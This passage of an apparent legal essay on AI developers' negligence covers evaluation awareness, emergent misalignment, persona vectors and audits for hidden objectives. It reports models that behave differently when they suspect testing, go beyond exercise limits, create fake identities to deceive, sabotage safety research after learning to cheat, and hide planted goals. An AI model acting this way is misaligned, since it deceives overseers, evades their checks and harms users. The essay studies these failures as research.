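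The advantage was smaller for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. The comparison is imperfect because several models had done the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either Astra or Sol showed such signs, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

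Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experimental evidence that awareness can make models look safer. Models in the study took more covert actions after researchers removed their reasoning about being in a test.

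A model may also behave worse in a test because it suspects the setting is simulated. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity problems, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, and in some runs it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. Such results are still relevant to real use, because a model that acts recklessly whenever it believes it is in a test is dangerous if it sometimes believes this by mistake. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before they went beyond their instructions.

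Some testers have concluded that they can't rely on their results. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it judged that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

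Training can make the problem worse. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to some it had used in training. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over the later stages of training. Anthropic reported that its newer Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models.

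A developer can check for this by comparing how often a model mentions tests in evaluations and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for the Beam model, except in tests where users try to get around its safeguards. But this check can miss cases where a model is aware of being tested and doesn't say so. Anthropic found such cases in its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, and detecting them requires looking inside the model.

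### Changes after release

A forecast made before release also depends on people continuing to use the model in much the same way. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not study what happens when use changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the service may explain part of this.

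Forecasts for the GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The difference gives some idea of how much old data matters. WildChat is still useful because an outside researcher, or an injured person's expert witness, could use it to test a chatbot without the developer's data. It would be much less useful for testing an agent, whose work depends on tools that those conversations don't contain.

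New tools and instructions can change behavior more abruptly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, a rate about 30 times lower. A developer that forecasts its agent's behavior under carefully written instructions may badly underestimate how often the agent will fail for customers who write careless ones.

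*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that assessment continue after release, since some of a model's behavior may appear only in circumstances that were absent from its training. Deployment also provides far more data than any test. The hypothetical agent completes 30 million tasks in about nine days, and would do serious damage in about three of those tasks. A developer monitoring the agent could learn within days about a danger that 100,000 test tasks would almost certainly have missed, but only after customers had suffered the damage.

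## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

Researchers hope to get earlier warnings of failures by studying a model's training data and the computations inside the finished model. Much of their work concerns a failure that most of the field did not expect.

### The insecure code experiment

In 2024, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying how well language models can describe their own behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model usually wrote insecure code. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, so the researchers began asking it about other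 things. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, praised Nazis and said that AIs should enslave humans.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 5.9 percent on a larger set of questions. These figures don't estimate harm in ordinary use, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict it.

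The insecure code was not enough to cause the problem. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same code, but changed the requests so that users asked for security flaws, for example to study them in a class. That copy did not show similar misalignment, so the intent implied by the examples seems to matter as well as their content. A developer that inspected only the replies could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

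Few companies would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40 percent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the insecure code research, describes a more realistic case. Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding exercises, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers had it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

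A few bad examples in a large dataset may do less damage. OpenAI researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, and found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. For medical advice, the threshold was 25 percent bad examples.

### Had experts expected it?

Before publishing, Evans's team surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have predicted the result. The team put its real findings into a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each one would be. The respondents found the real findings highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans (Evans, quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). Evans told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalization.

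The scientists who reviewed the work for *Nature* disagreed about this. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee called the result "very surprising". Another pointed to earlier research showing that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and argued that a narrow dataset could therefore be expected to undo refusals on every topic. Betley's team replied that the insecure code models had a different problem, because they usually still refused harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

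The survey is better evidence than either referee's opinion because its respondents, unlike the referees, did not know which results were real and so were not exposed to hindsight bias. The referees' disagreement resembles the argument in court about how specifically to describe a harm. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on unsafe data could weaken a model's safeguards, but apparently nobody had predicted that fine-tuning on flawed code would lead a model to recommend murder. A developer whose model behaved this way in 2024 could make a good case that the harm was unforeseeable. That case would be harder to make after the first paper appeared in February 2025.

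### Tracking a character trait

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some character traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, so that moving the activations in that direction makes the model's answers more sycophantic, for example, or more malicious. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

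1. Have the model answer questions in a way that shows the trait, and then in a way that does not.
2. Average the activations for each group of answers.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector, v.

A developer can then calculate v · a to measure how far any new activations, a, point in the direction of v. If this score rises during training, the model may be acquiring the trait. The developer can also strengthen the trait by adding v to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting v.

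Persona vectors can also help a developer to screen data before training on it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the calculation, which compares the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = v · (a for the training answer − a for the model's own answer)

Suppose a training answer measures 5 in the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same question measures 1. The score is the difference, 4, a warning that training on this example could make the model more malicious. If both answers measured 5, the score would be zero, and the example would teach the model little new.

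The calculation takes little computing time. Kowal and colleagues screened 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example would change the model. A cruder version that skips the model's own answers took 57 seconds. The researchers tried the crude version on a public collection of real conversations, a small part of which was toxic. Fine-tuning a small model on all of the data raised its score for malicious behavior from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning it on only the safest 5 percent raised the score only to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well, so a developer in that position would have given up almost nothing by screening the data.

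Screening worked less well when the training data concerned a different subject from the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent. When the data contained mathematical mistakes, for example, the crude version sometimes completely failed to identify the examples that made the model malicious. This is a serious weakness because the danger of emergent misalignment is that it spreads from one subject to another.

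In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the screen on data that looked harmless. For each of 12 facts that a model already believed, they produced two datasets asserting the same falsehood. They produced the first by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions from both datasets before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first dataset made the model more misaligned, apparently because the model kept representing the true fact internally while stating the false one.

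Persona vectors correctly indicated that both datasets contained falsehoods, but the two datasets got similar scores, so the scores could not show which was more dangerous. A conventional safety filter did worse, flagging at most 2.2 percent of the false examples, although it and another filter had caught 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also point out that a developer has to choose the traits in advance. A vector for dishonesty may give no warning of a failure that involves another trait. Screening therefore helps developers detect dangers they have already imagined, but does much less to reveal new kinds.

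A correct warning does not always lead to a safe remedy. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which a seemingly sensible safeguard, steering a model away from a malicious persona during training, raised the rate of misalignment from about 24 to 51 percent. The researchers made only one training run of each kind, so the result is tentative, but developers should still test such a safeguard before relying on it.

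### Searching for causes among millions of features

Finding a persona vector requires someone to name a trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with the model's activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks activations down into many simpler components called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and researchers work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

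The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most, then strengthened each to see how the model's answers changed. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment. One responded to toxic speech, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

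This feature was active in every misaligned model the team examined. It sometimes revealed a problem before the team's ordinary tests did, so Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early-warning system. The misalignment was also easy to fix. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, training on just 200 benign examples removed it completely. Under the Hand formula, there would be a strong case that a developer who ignored such a warning was negligent.

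But the team had chosen the feature because it distinguished misaligned models, then reported its accuracy on models from the same study. Its accuracy would probably be lower for a new model with a different problem.

Later research helps explain where such features come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents of the kind developers use for initial training. The documents that most strongly matched the harmful features included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen a character that the model had already learned to imitate from ordinary human writing.

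### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

Researchers test whether these methods would work on an unknown problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

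The experiment suggests that a developer can learn things about its own model that an outsider can't. But it involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams also searched the training data and experimented with prompts, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a particular country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

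Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. One internal method, which steered the model toward honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. But internal methods raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing.

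Part of the difficulty lay with the investigating agent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, could not separate from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might do better with the same tools.

The scoring also gives little information about false reports of flaws. An investigation could include nine wrong guesses and still count as a success. And because all 56 models had a planted flaw, the experiment could not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

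Simpler methods have done well in other comparisons too. *Pando* (2026) separates models that explain their behavior truthfully from those that give misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were truthful, asking questions worked at least as well as every internal method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who used only a model's outputs did best when the model often mentioned its planted bias. Interpretability is therefore most useful when a model's explanations are missing or false, but interpretability findings are also hardest to check in those cases.

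### Internal evidence in system cards

Some developers already look inside their new models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter on such methods. It covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the internal representations behind destructive actions.

According to the card for the later Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Testers could see the actions but could not tell from them whether the model knew it was crossing a line. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that the actions were "transgressive" while it took them.

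That finding could change what counts as a sensible precaution. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the model had misunderstood its limits, but if it recognized them and went ahead anyway, the developer would have more reason to block dangerous actions or require a person's approval for them. The developer could also try to stop the model whenever the internal signal appeared.

A plaintiff might argue that a careful company would have built such a stopping mechanism. To assess that argument, a jury would need to know how often the signal appears before destructive actions and how often during harmless work. An agent helping with a crime novel or testing a company's defenses might also produce activations related to transgression. If so, the mechanism would interrupt much useful work, and a court applying the Hand formula would count those interruptions as part of the burden of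 taking the precaution.

Jurors could also take the word "aware" too literally and imagine that the model had a guilty mind. In a negligence case, though, they have to judge the developer's conduct, and the finding is relevant because of what the developer could have done with it.

Internal analysis can also help developers judge their own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use internally, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

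### How much do these methods explain?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a large model's computation they understand. In the OpenAI study, the team examined activations at only one layer in the middle of GPT-4o and closely studied only 10 of 2.1 million features.

Qureshi, summarizing the interview with Evans, compares a persona vector to a dial that can increase or decrease a trait. Turning the dial shows that the vector affects behavior, but it does not explain everything the model has learned about a complicated idea such as evil. A newer method, the activation oracle, uses a second language model to describe activations in ordinary language. Its results so far are mixed, and a description may be wrong even if it reads well.

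Detectors also have no agreed error rates for models in general use, so it is hard to know whether a warning is a weak hint or fairly strong evidence. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which are misaligned, and the detector catches 9 of them. If it also gives false alarms for 5 percent of the other 990, it will produce about 50 false warnings, and only about 15 percent of all its warnings will be correct. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent, about 65 percent will be correct.

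### What could an expert tell a court?

An expert could present some of these findings today as warning signs. If a developer's screening showed that a dataset was likely to make its agent dishonest, a careful company would probably test the agent for dishonesty before releasing it. The screening result would give the company a specific reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the agent was dangerous. A clean result would help the defense much less, because persona vectors can miss traits that nobody thought to check.

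Internal evidence can also help explain an accident after it happens. It is most convincing when the expert changes something and observes the effect. If the agent stops misbehaving after the expert retrains it without the suspect examples, those examples probably contributed to the problem. Weakening a feature can provide similar evidence.

Simply finding a feature with an ominous name is much weaker evidence, because an expert who already knows about the accident can probably find one among millions that seems to explain it. Even a sound explanation may not show that the accident was foreseeable, since the expert may have used a method that did not exist when the developer released the model, or searched for a cause that nobody had reason to suspect.

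No expert could yet use interpretability to give a court a general prediction of harm with a known error rate. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony may consider a method's known or potential rate of error. Testimony can be admitted without an error rate, but the other side has an obvious reason to challenge it. OpenAI's method of replaying conversations is closer to having a known error rate, because the company has compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. For the hypothetical agent, a warning sign found inside the model might justify more tests of remote machinery operation, but it could not show whether the agent would do serious damage once in a million tasks or once in 10 million.

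## When must a careful developer use a new test?

Researchers publish more tests than any developer could run, and some of the tests don't work, so no court would expect a company to run them all. But a company can't safely wait until all its competitors have adopted a useful test. Whether it must use a test depends mainly on how likely the danger seems and how much it would cost to reveal the danger with that test.

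### From research result to legal duty

X-rays became part of careful medical practice within a few years of Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrating their use in 1895. According to Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), cautious doctors at first thought of them as a toy. By 1897, American courts had begun to accept X-ray photographs as evidence. Surgeons were soon advised to X-ray any unusually difficult case, if only for their own protection.

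A new AI test may take longer to become a legal expectation. It can pass through six steps, though not always in this order:

1. Publication: researchers report a danger or a way of detecting it. A competent developer should learn of an important result, but a single paper may be wrong.
2. Replication: other teams find the same thing, preferably in different models.
3. Affordability: somebody turns the result into a reasonably reliable check that a developer can run at a reasonable cost.
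4. Adoption by a competitor: a company uses the check on a commercial model, which shows that it is practical.
5. Custom: most of the industry uses the check, and a company that doesn't has to explain why.
6. Written standard: a standards body or regulator tells developers to use it.

A court could first find a breach at the third step, when a competent developer should know about the danger and has an affordable way to check for it. The tugboat and glaucoma cases both show that a court can require a precaution before it becomes customary. A plaintiff's case becomes much stronger at the fourth step, because the developer can no longer argue that the check works only in a laboratory.

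A developer has a good defense before the danger is well known. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) describes an 1856 English case, *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks*, in which a fire hydrant system failed during an exceptionally cold winter and flooded a house. Ice had covered the plugs meant to pop out and relieve the pressure. Clearing the ice would have been easy, but the system was so new that the company had not realized this was necessary. The court overturned a jury verdict for the homeowner.

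According to Hurwitz and Lu, industries have usually written safety standards after long experience with accidents, but governments and companies began writing them for AI before developers had agreed on good practice. The US government's standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It describes how organizations should identify and manage risks, but does not list tests that a model must pass.

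A developer therefore can't assume that following such a framework will protect it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat noncompliance alone as enough to prove negligence. Their survey of cases was small and they drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, but the finding fits Hand's rule about custom. They also found that plaintiffs can sometimes use a standard adopted after an accident to show that a precaution was already feasible, even if nobody yet expected it.

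Custom is harder to establish. Choi wrote in 2024 that scholars had proposed many duties for people who build AI models but agreed on little about what those duties should contain. Choi suggested strict liability for now, which would make a missing test less important because the developer would pay whether or not it had been careless. Later, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts had agreed on a baseline, and defer to professional custom on matters of judgment, such as some choices about training data. On this view, a test with a measured error rate would help make a question less a matter of judgment, because experts could argue about figures instead of preferences.

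### How far has emergent misalignment come?

In little more than a year, emergent misalignment went from a surprising result to a danger that developers could check for. The table shows how far it has moved through the six steps.

| Step | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publication | The insecure code paper appeared in February 2025. |
| Replication | Later in 2025, OpenAI and other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice. |
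| Affordability | Developers could question a fine-tuned model cheaply from the start. Persona vectors followed in 2025, and faster methods of screening training data in 2026. |
| Adoption by a competitor | Partial. Anthropic's April 2026 system card described monitoring a model's activations during training, but for a wider range of problems. |
| Custom | Not established. |
| Written standard | NIST's general framework does not prescribe a particular check. |

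The cheapest check needs no new technology. A developer can ask its fine-tuned model questions unrelated to the training data, as the original researchers did. If the model gives misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 50 answers is about 1 in 70,000. The difficult part was realizing that training a model on flawed code might change its answers on unrelated subjects such as murder.

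By late 2025, a jury could therefore reasonably have found a breach if a company had fine-tuned a model on code it knew to be flawed, tested only how well the model programmed, and then released it as a general assistant. The company would have a much better defense if it had asked the questions and received good answers. At a misalignment rate of 1 percent, a sample of 50 answers would miss the problem about 60 percent of the time, and a model that misbehaves only after a trigger word might answer any number of ordinary questions well.

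It would be harder to fault a company for not screening its data with persona vectors. The company could no longer easily point to the cost as an excuse, but it could point to the method's blind spots and unknown error rates. A careful developer might use the method as an extra check, but a court would have less reason to require it.

### What finding out is worth

Under the Hand formula, a test is an unusual precaution because it prevents no harm by itself. It is valuable only if the result might change what the developer does.

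The hypothetical agent causes $6 million of harm a year, assuming that it has the fault. Before testing, the developer doesn't know whether it does. Suppose that a reasonable developer would put the chance at 50 percent, and that an agent without the fault causes no serious damage. A safeguard, such as human approval for operating machinery remotely, costs $1 million a year and prevents 80 percent of the harm. If the fault exists:

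80% × $6 million = $4.8 million of harm prevented

$4.8 million − $1 million = $3.8 million net saving

If the fault doesn't exist, the safeguard wastes $1 million. A perfectly accurate test would let the developer install the safeguard only when it was needed. Compared with doing nothing, finding out is therefore worth:

50% × $3.8 million = $1.9 million

A forecast that gave the answer for $200,000 would clearly be worth buying. A developer that neither bought it nor installed the safeguard would have trouble defending itself under the formula.

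The developer could also look for the fault by brute force, with the 30 million test runs needed to detect such a rare failure. At $0.50 each, these would cost $15 million. Even if the fault were certain to exist, the developer could save only $3.8 million in a year, so under the formula it would not have to run the test.

A developer could skip the forecast and install the safeguard. On average this would save $1.4 million, which is half of $4.8 million, less the safeguard's $1 million cost. The forecast would raise the average saving to $1.9 million by avoiding unneeded safeguards, and the extra $500,000 is still more than the forecast costs. But a developer that had already installed the safeguard would have a good answer to the complaint that it should have tested.

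The result depends heavily on the initial chance of a fault, which statisticians call the prior. The forecast pays for itself compared with doing nothing if:

prior × $3.8 million > $200,000

The forecast is worth its cost only if the developer already thinks there is at least about a 5 percent chance that the fault exists. If the developer is already more than 80 percent sure that it exists, the forecast is unlikely to change the decision, and the developer should spend the money on the safeguard instead.

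| Prior chance of the fault | Cheapest course overall |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Neither the forecast nor the safeguard |
| About 5% to 80% | Buy the forecast, and install the safeguard if it finds the fault |
| Above 80% | Install the safeguard without waiting for a forecast |

Lacking a forecast hurts a developer's defense most when the prior probability that the agent needs the safeguard is between about 5 and 21 percent. In that range, installing the safeguard without a forecast would cost more than it saved on average, so the forecast is the only economical way to discover that the agent needs it.

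This calculation shows why research can create a duty to test. When a team publishes evidence of a danger and others replicate it, a reasonable developer has to raise its estimate of the chance of a fault. A cheaper test also lowers the break-even point. At $20,000, the forecast would be worth buying even if the chance of a fault were only about 0.5 percent.

Larger stakes can have the same effect. If each incident caused $500,000 of damage instead of $50,000, the safeguard would save $47 million a year after its own cost. At a prior of 50 percent, finding out would then be worth $23.5 million. Even the $15 million brute-force test would be worthwhile, unless the developer could get the same answer more cheaply.

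No jury would follow this arithmetic exactly, and opposing experts would disagree about the prior. A developer could still use such a calculation to decide which tests to run and to record why it rejected the others. The record would be more convincing if the developer used the same prior to estimate the agent's risk and to decide whether to test for it.

### New safety tools create new ways to be negligent

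Better safety technology can make accidents rarer while making each remaining accident easier to blame on somebody. The law professor Mark Grady proposed this in 1988 to explain the growth of medical malpractice suits. *Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter, 2010) describes technology as moving risk from nature into human control, and uses the example of a kidney dialysis machine. A hospital buys the machine once, but the staff must connect it properly to every patient, test it, monitor the patient's progress and maintain the equipment. They can make mistakes in any of these tasks that nobody could have made before the machine existed.

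*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) distinguishes durable precautions from ones that people must keep repeating. For example, an airline installs a radar once, but the crew must watch it on every flight. Courts use something like the Hand formula to decide whether the airline should have bought the radar, but they are usually much stricter about a failure to watch it. In a 1931 case, an amusement park employee had to brake each roller coaster car before a curve. He failed to brake one car and it left the track. The court treated the lapse as negligence without asking how reliable he normally was.

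Grady calls such a lapse a compliance error. He argues that nobody can repeat a task perfectly forever, so negligence law contains a "pocket of strict liability" in which even people who take a sensible amount of care will sometimes have to pay damages.

De Mot and Depoorter show how perfect care can cost too much with the example of a nurse who must check a machine 500 times. Each check costs $100, and each missed check carries a 2 percent chance of $100,000 in harm. With $5,000 of training, the nurse remembers 99 percent of the checks, and the expected total cost is $64,500, including the harm from the five she forgets. With $25,000 of training, she never forgets, but the total rises to $75,000. Although the cheaper training is better overall, a patient injured after a missed check could have a strong negligence claim.

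Grady's theory helps explain why two similar disappearances led to different court rulings. In one case, a commercial plane vanished between Alaska and Seattle in normal weather, and the court let the passengers' families rely on *res ipsa loquitur* to show carelessness. In the other, a crab boat disappeared in good weather, and the court refused to infer carelessness. Grady reasons that a human lapse was more likely to have caused the plane's disappearance because its crew had far more equipment to monitor and maintain.

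AI developers could be in much the same position as the airline. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 versions of its agent a year, including versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and 1 percent have a dangerous fault. As long as nobody knows how to detect the fault, 10 faulty versions reach customers every year, and the developer isn't negligent for failing to find it. Then researchers invent a perfect check, and the developer runs it on 99 percent of its versions. A faulty version now gets through only about once in 10 years, but anyone it injures can point to the check the developer forgot to run. If the developer's own procedures required the check, the plaintiff could cite those procedures too. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts have treated a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure increased the risk.

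Software can partly solve this problem. A developer can program its release system to reject any version that has not passed the check, which turns a task that people must remember into a durable precaution. This works less well for monitoring after release, because someone still has to decide what to do about each warning. De Mot and Depoorter point out that doing one such task can make it harder to remember others, as when a doctor who checks one machine every ten minutes for fear of a lawsuit finds it harder to remember another. An employee reviewing thousands of mostly false warnings could easily overlook a real one.

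Other evidence suggests that courts are more forgiving than Grady first thought. Paul Heald replied in *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* that courts consider the effort of remembering, and that juries may find that a reasonable person can forget. Grady himself described a case in which a jury excused a lawyer who had missed a filing deadline. By 2019 he had concluded that American juries routinely forgive such lapses and that courts increasingly let those verdicts stand. But a company can't count on forgiveness, particularly if it could have automated the step that its employee forgot.

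The growth in claims may also be temporary. According to the Pew Project on Medical Liability, studies of particular medical technologies show that malpractice claims rise when doctors adopt a new technology, then level off. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will face the most claims of this kind soon after adopting a new check, before they have learned to use it consistently.

### Would the test have prevented the injury?

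A plaintiff who proves that the developer should have run a test must still connect the missing test to the injury. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil doubts that many plaintiffs could do this. If a model gave someone dangerous physical advice, for example, the plaintiff would have to show that further testing would have uncovered the problem, and that the developer would then have withheld the model or added a safeguard. Both may be hard to prove because models are so opaque. Weil considers this difficulty another reason for strict liability.

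Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A hospital mistakenly told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, caused her disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

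Courts have made similar allowances elsewhere. If a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew discovered he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain decided not to search. The court made the shipowner pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the sailor. The case is a good comparison for a developer's failure to run a test, although maritime law is unusually generous to sailors.

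The *Zuchowicz* rule is harder to apply to a missing test. Unlike an overdose, which puts more of a drug into the patient's body, failing to run a test leaves the model as dangerous as it was. The failure increases the risk to users only if the test would probably have found the fault and the developer would have acted on the result. California refused to recognize a separate duty to test breast implants because of the same difficulty. A judge might therefore apply the *Zuchowicz* rule to a well-established test but not to one of doubtful value.

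Better prediction makes this gap easier to close, because it shows how likely a test was to find the fault. The plaintiff's chance of success on causation depends on three probabilities:

chance that the test finds the fault × chance that the developer acts × chance that the safeguard prevents the injury

The earlier evaluation of 10,000 remote machinery tasks had a 63 percent chance of exposing the agent's fault, and the safeguard would have prevented 80 percent of injuries. Even if the developer would certainly have installed the safeguard after finding the fault, the chance that testing would have prevented the injury is only about 50 percent, right at the "more likely than not" threshold. If a better forecast would have found the fault 95 percent of the time, that chance rises to 76 percent. The plaintiff could then win as long as there was at least about a two-in-three chance that the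 developer would have installed the safeguard.

If a developer has kept the exact model and its settings, an expert can go back after an accident, run a test the developer omitted, and see whether it finds the fault. The expert should use the test as it existed before release, since a later version might detect faults that the earlier one would have missed. Such proof is rarely available for other products. For example, nobody could go back and carry out a long-term study of breast implants that the manufacturer should have started years earlier.

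The repeated test can also help the developer. If the expert runs it properly and the model passes, the developer can argue that testing would have changed nothing. A plaintiff who relied only on the model's opacity and the general value of testing would then have a weak case.

### How better prediction can protect a developer

A sound forecast of low risk is evidence of care. Suppose the $200,000 forecast had put the agent's failure rate at 1 in 100 million tasks. The expected harm would be $600,000 a year, and the safeguard would prevent $480,000 of it. Since the safeguard costs $1 million, the Hand formula would not require it. Without a forecast, the developer would have had to defend omitting the safeguard by appealing to uncertainty.

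The decision to omit the safeguard would still be sound if the true failure rate were twice the forecast, because the safeguard would be worthwhile only at a rate above about 1 in 48 million. But OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and an error that large would mean an expected harm of $12.6 million. The developer would therefore also have to show that its method was reliable for this kind of behavior.

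Negligence law gives a company a reason to do this work even when a disaster could bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan explains that under strict liability, a company that would lose all its assets anyway has little financial reason to make a catastrophe somewhat smaller. Under negligence, its lawyers can tell executives that following or exceeding the best testing practices might save the company, because a jury could find that it took reasonable care.

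Forecasts can also prevent excessive precautions. A company that knows only that its agent sometimes fails may feel safer restricting it everywhere than requiring approval only for dangerous tasks. De Mot and Depoorter compare such precautions with defensive medicine, in which doctors choose procedures partly to reduce their own legal risk.

False alarms reduce these benefits. Suppose a forecast catches 80 percent of faulty agents and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. With a 50 percent prior, its value compared with doing nothing is:

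50% × 80% × $3.8 million = $1.52 million from real faults

50% × 10% × $1 million = $50,000 lost to unnecessary safeguards

After the $200,000 fee, the forecast's net benefit is $1.27 million. Installing the safeguard without a forecast would save $1.4 million, so the developer would do better not to buy the forecast. The forecast may still be useful when the fault is less likely, but the prior probability of a fault at which it breaks even rises from about 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. A court that ignored false alarms would require too much testing.

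Small developers may also object that a standard based on the best available methods could become one that only the richest laboratories can meet. OpenAI can replay huge numbers of recent ChatGPT conversations, but a new company has no such records. Negligence law does not normally excuse a defendant for having little money or less than average ability. Grady notes that the reasonable-person test works by averaging, so people who find it unusually hard or expensive to take care can be liable for failing to meet a standard that is easy for others.

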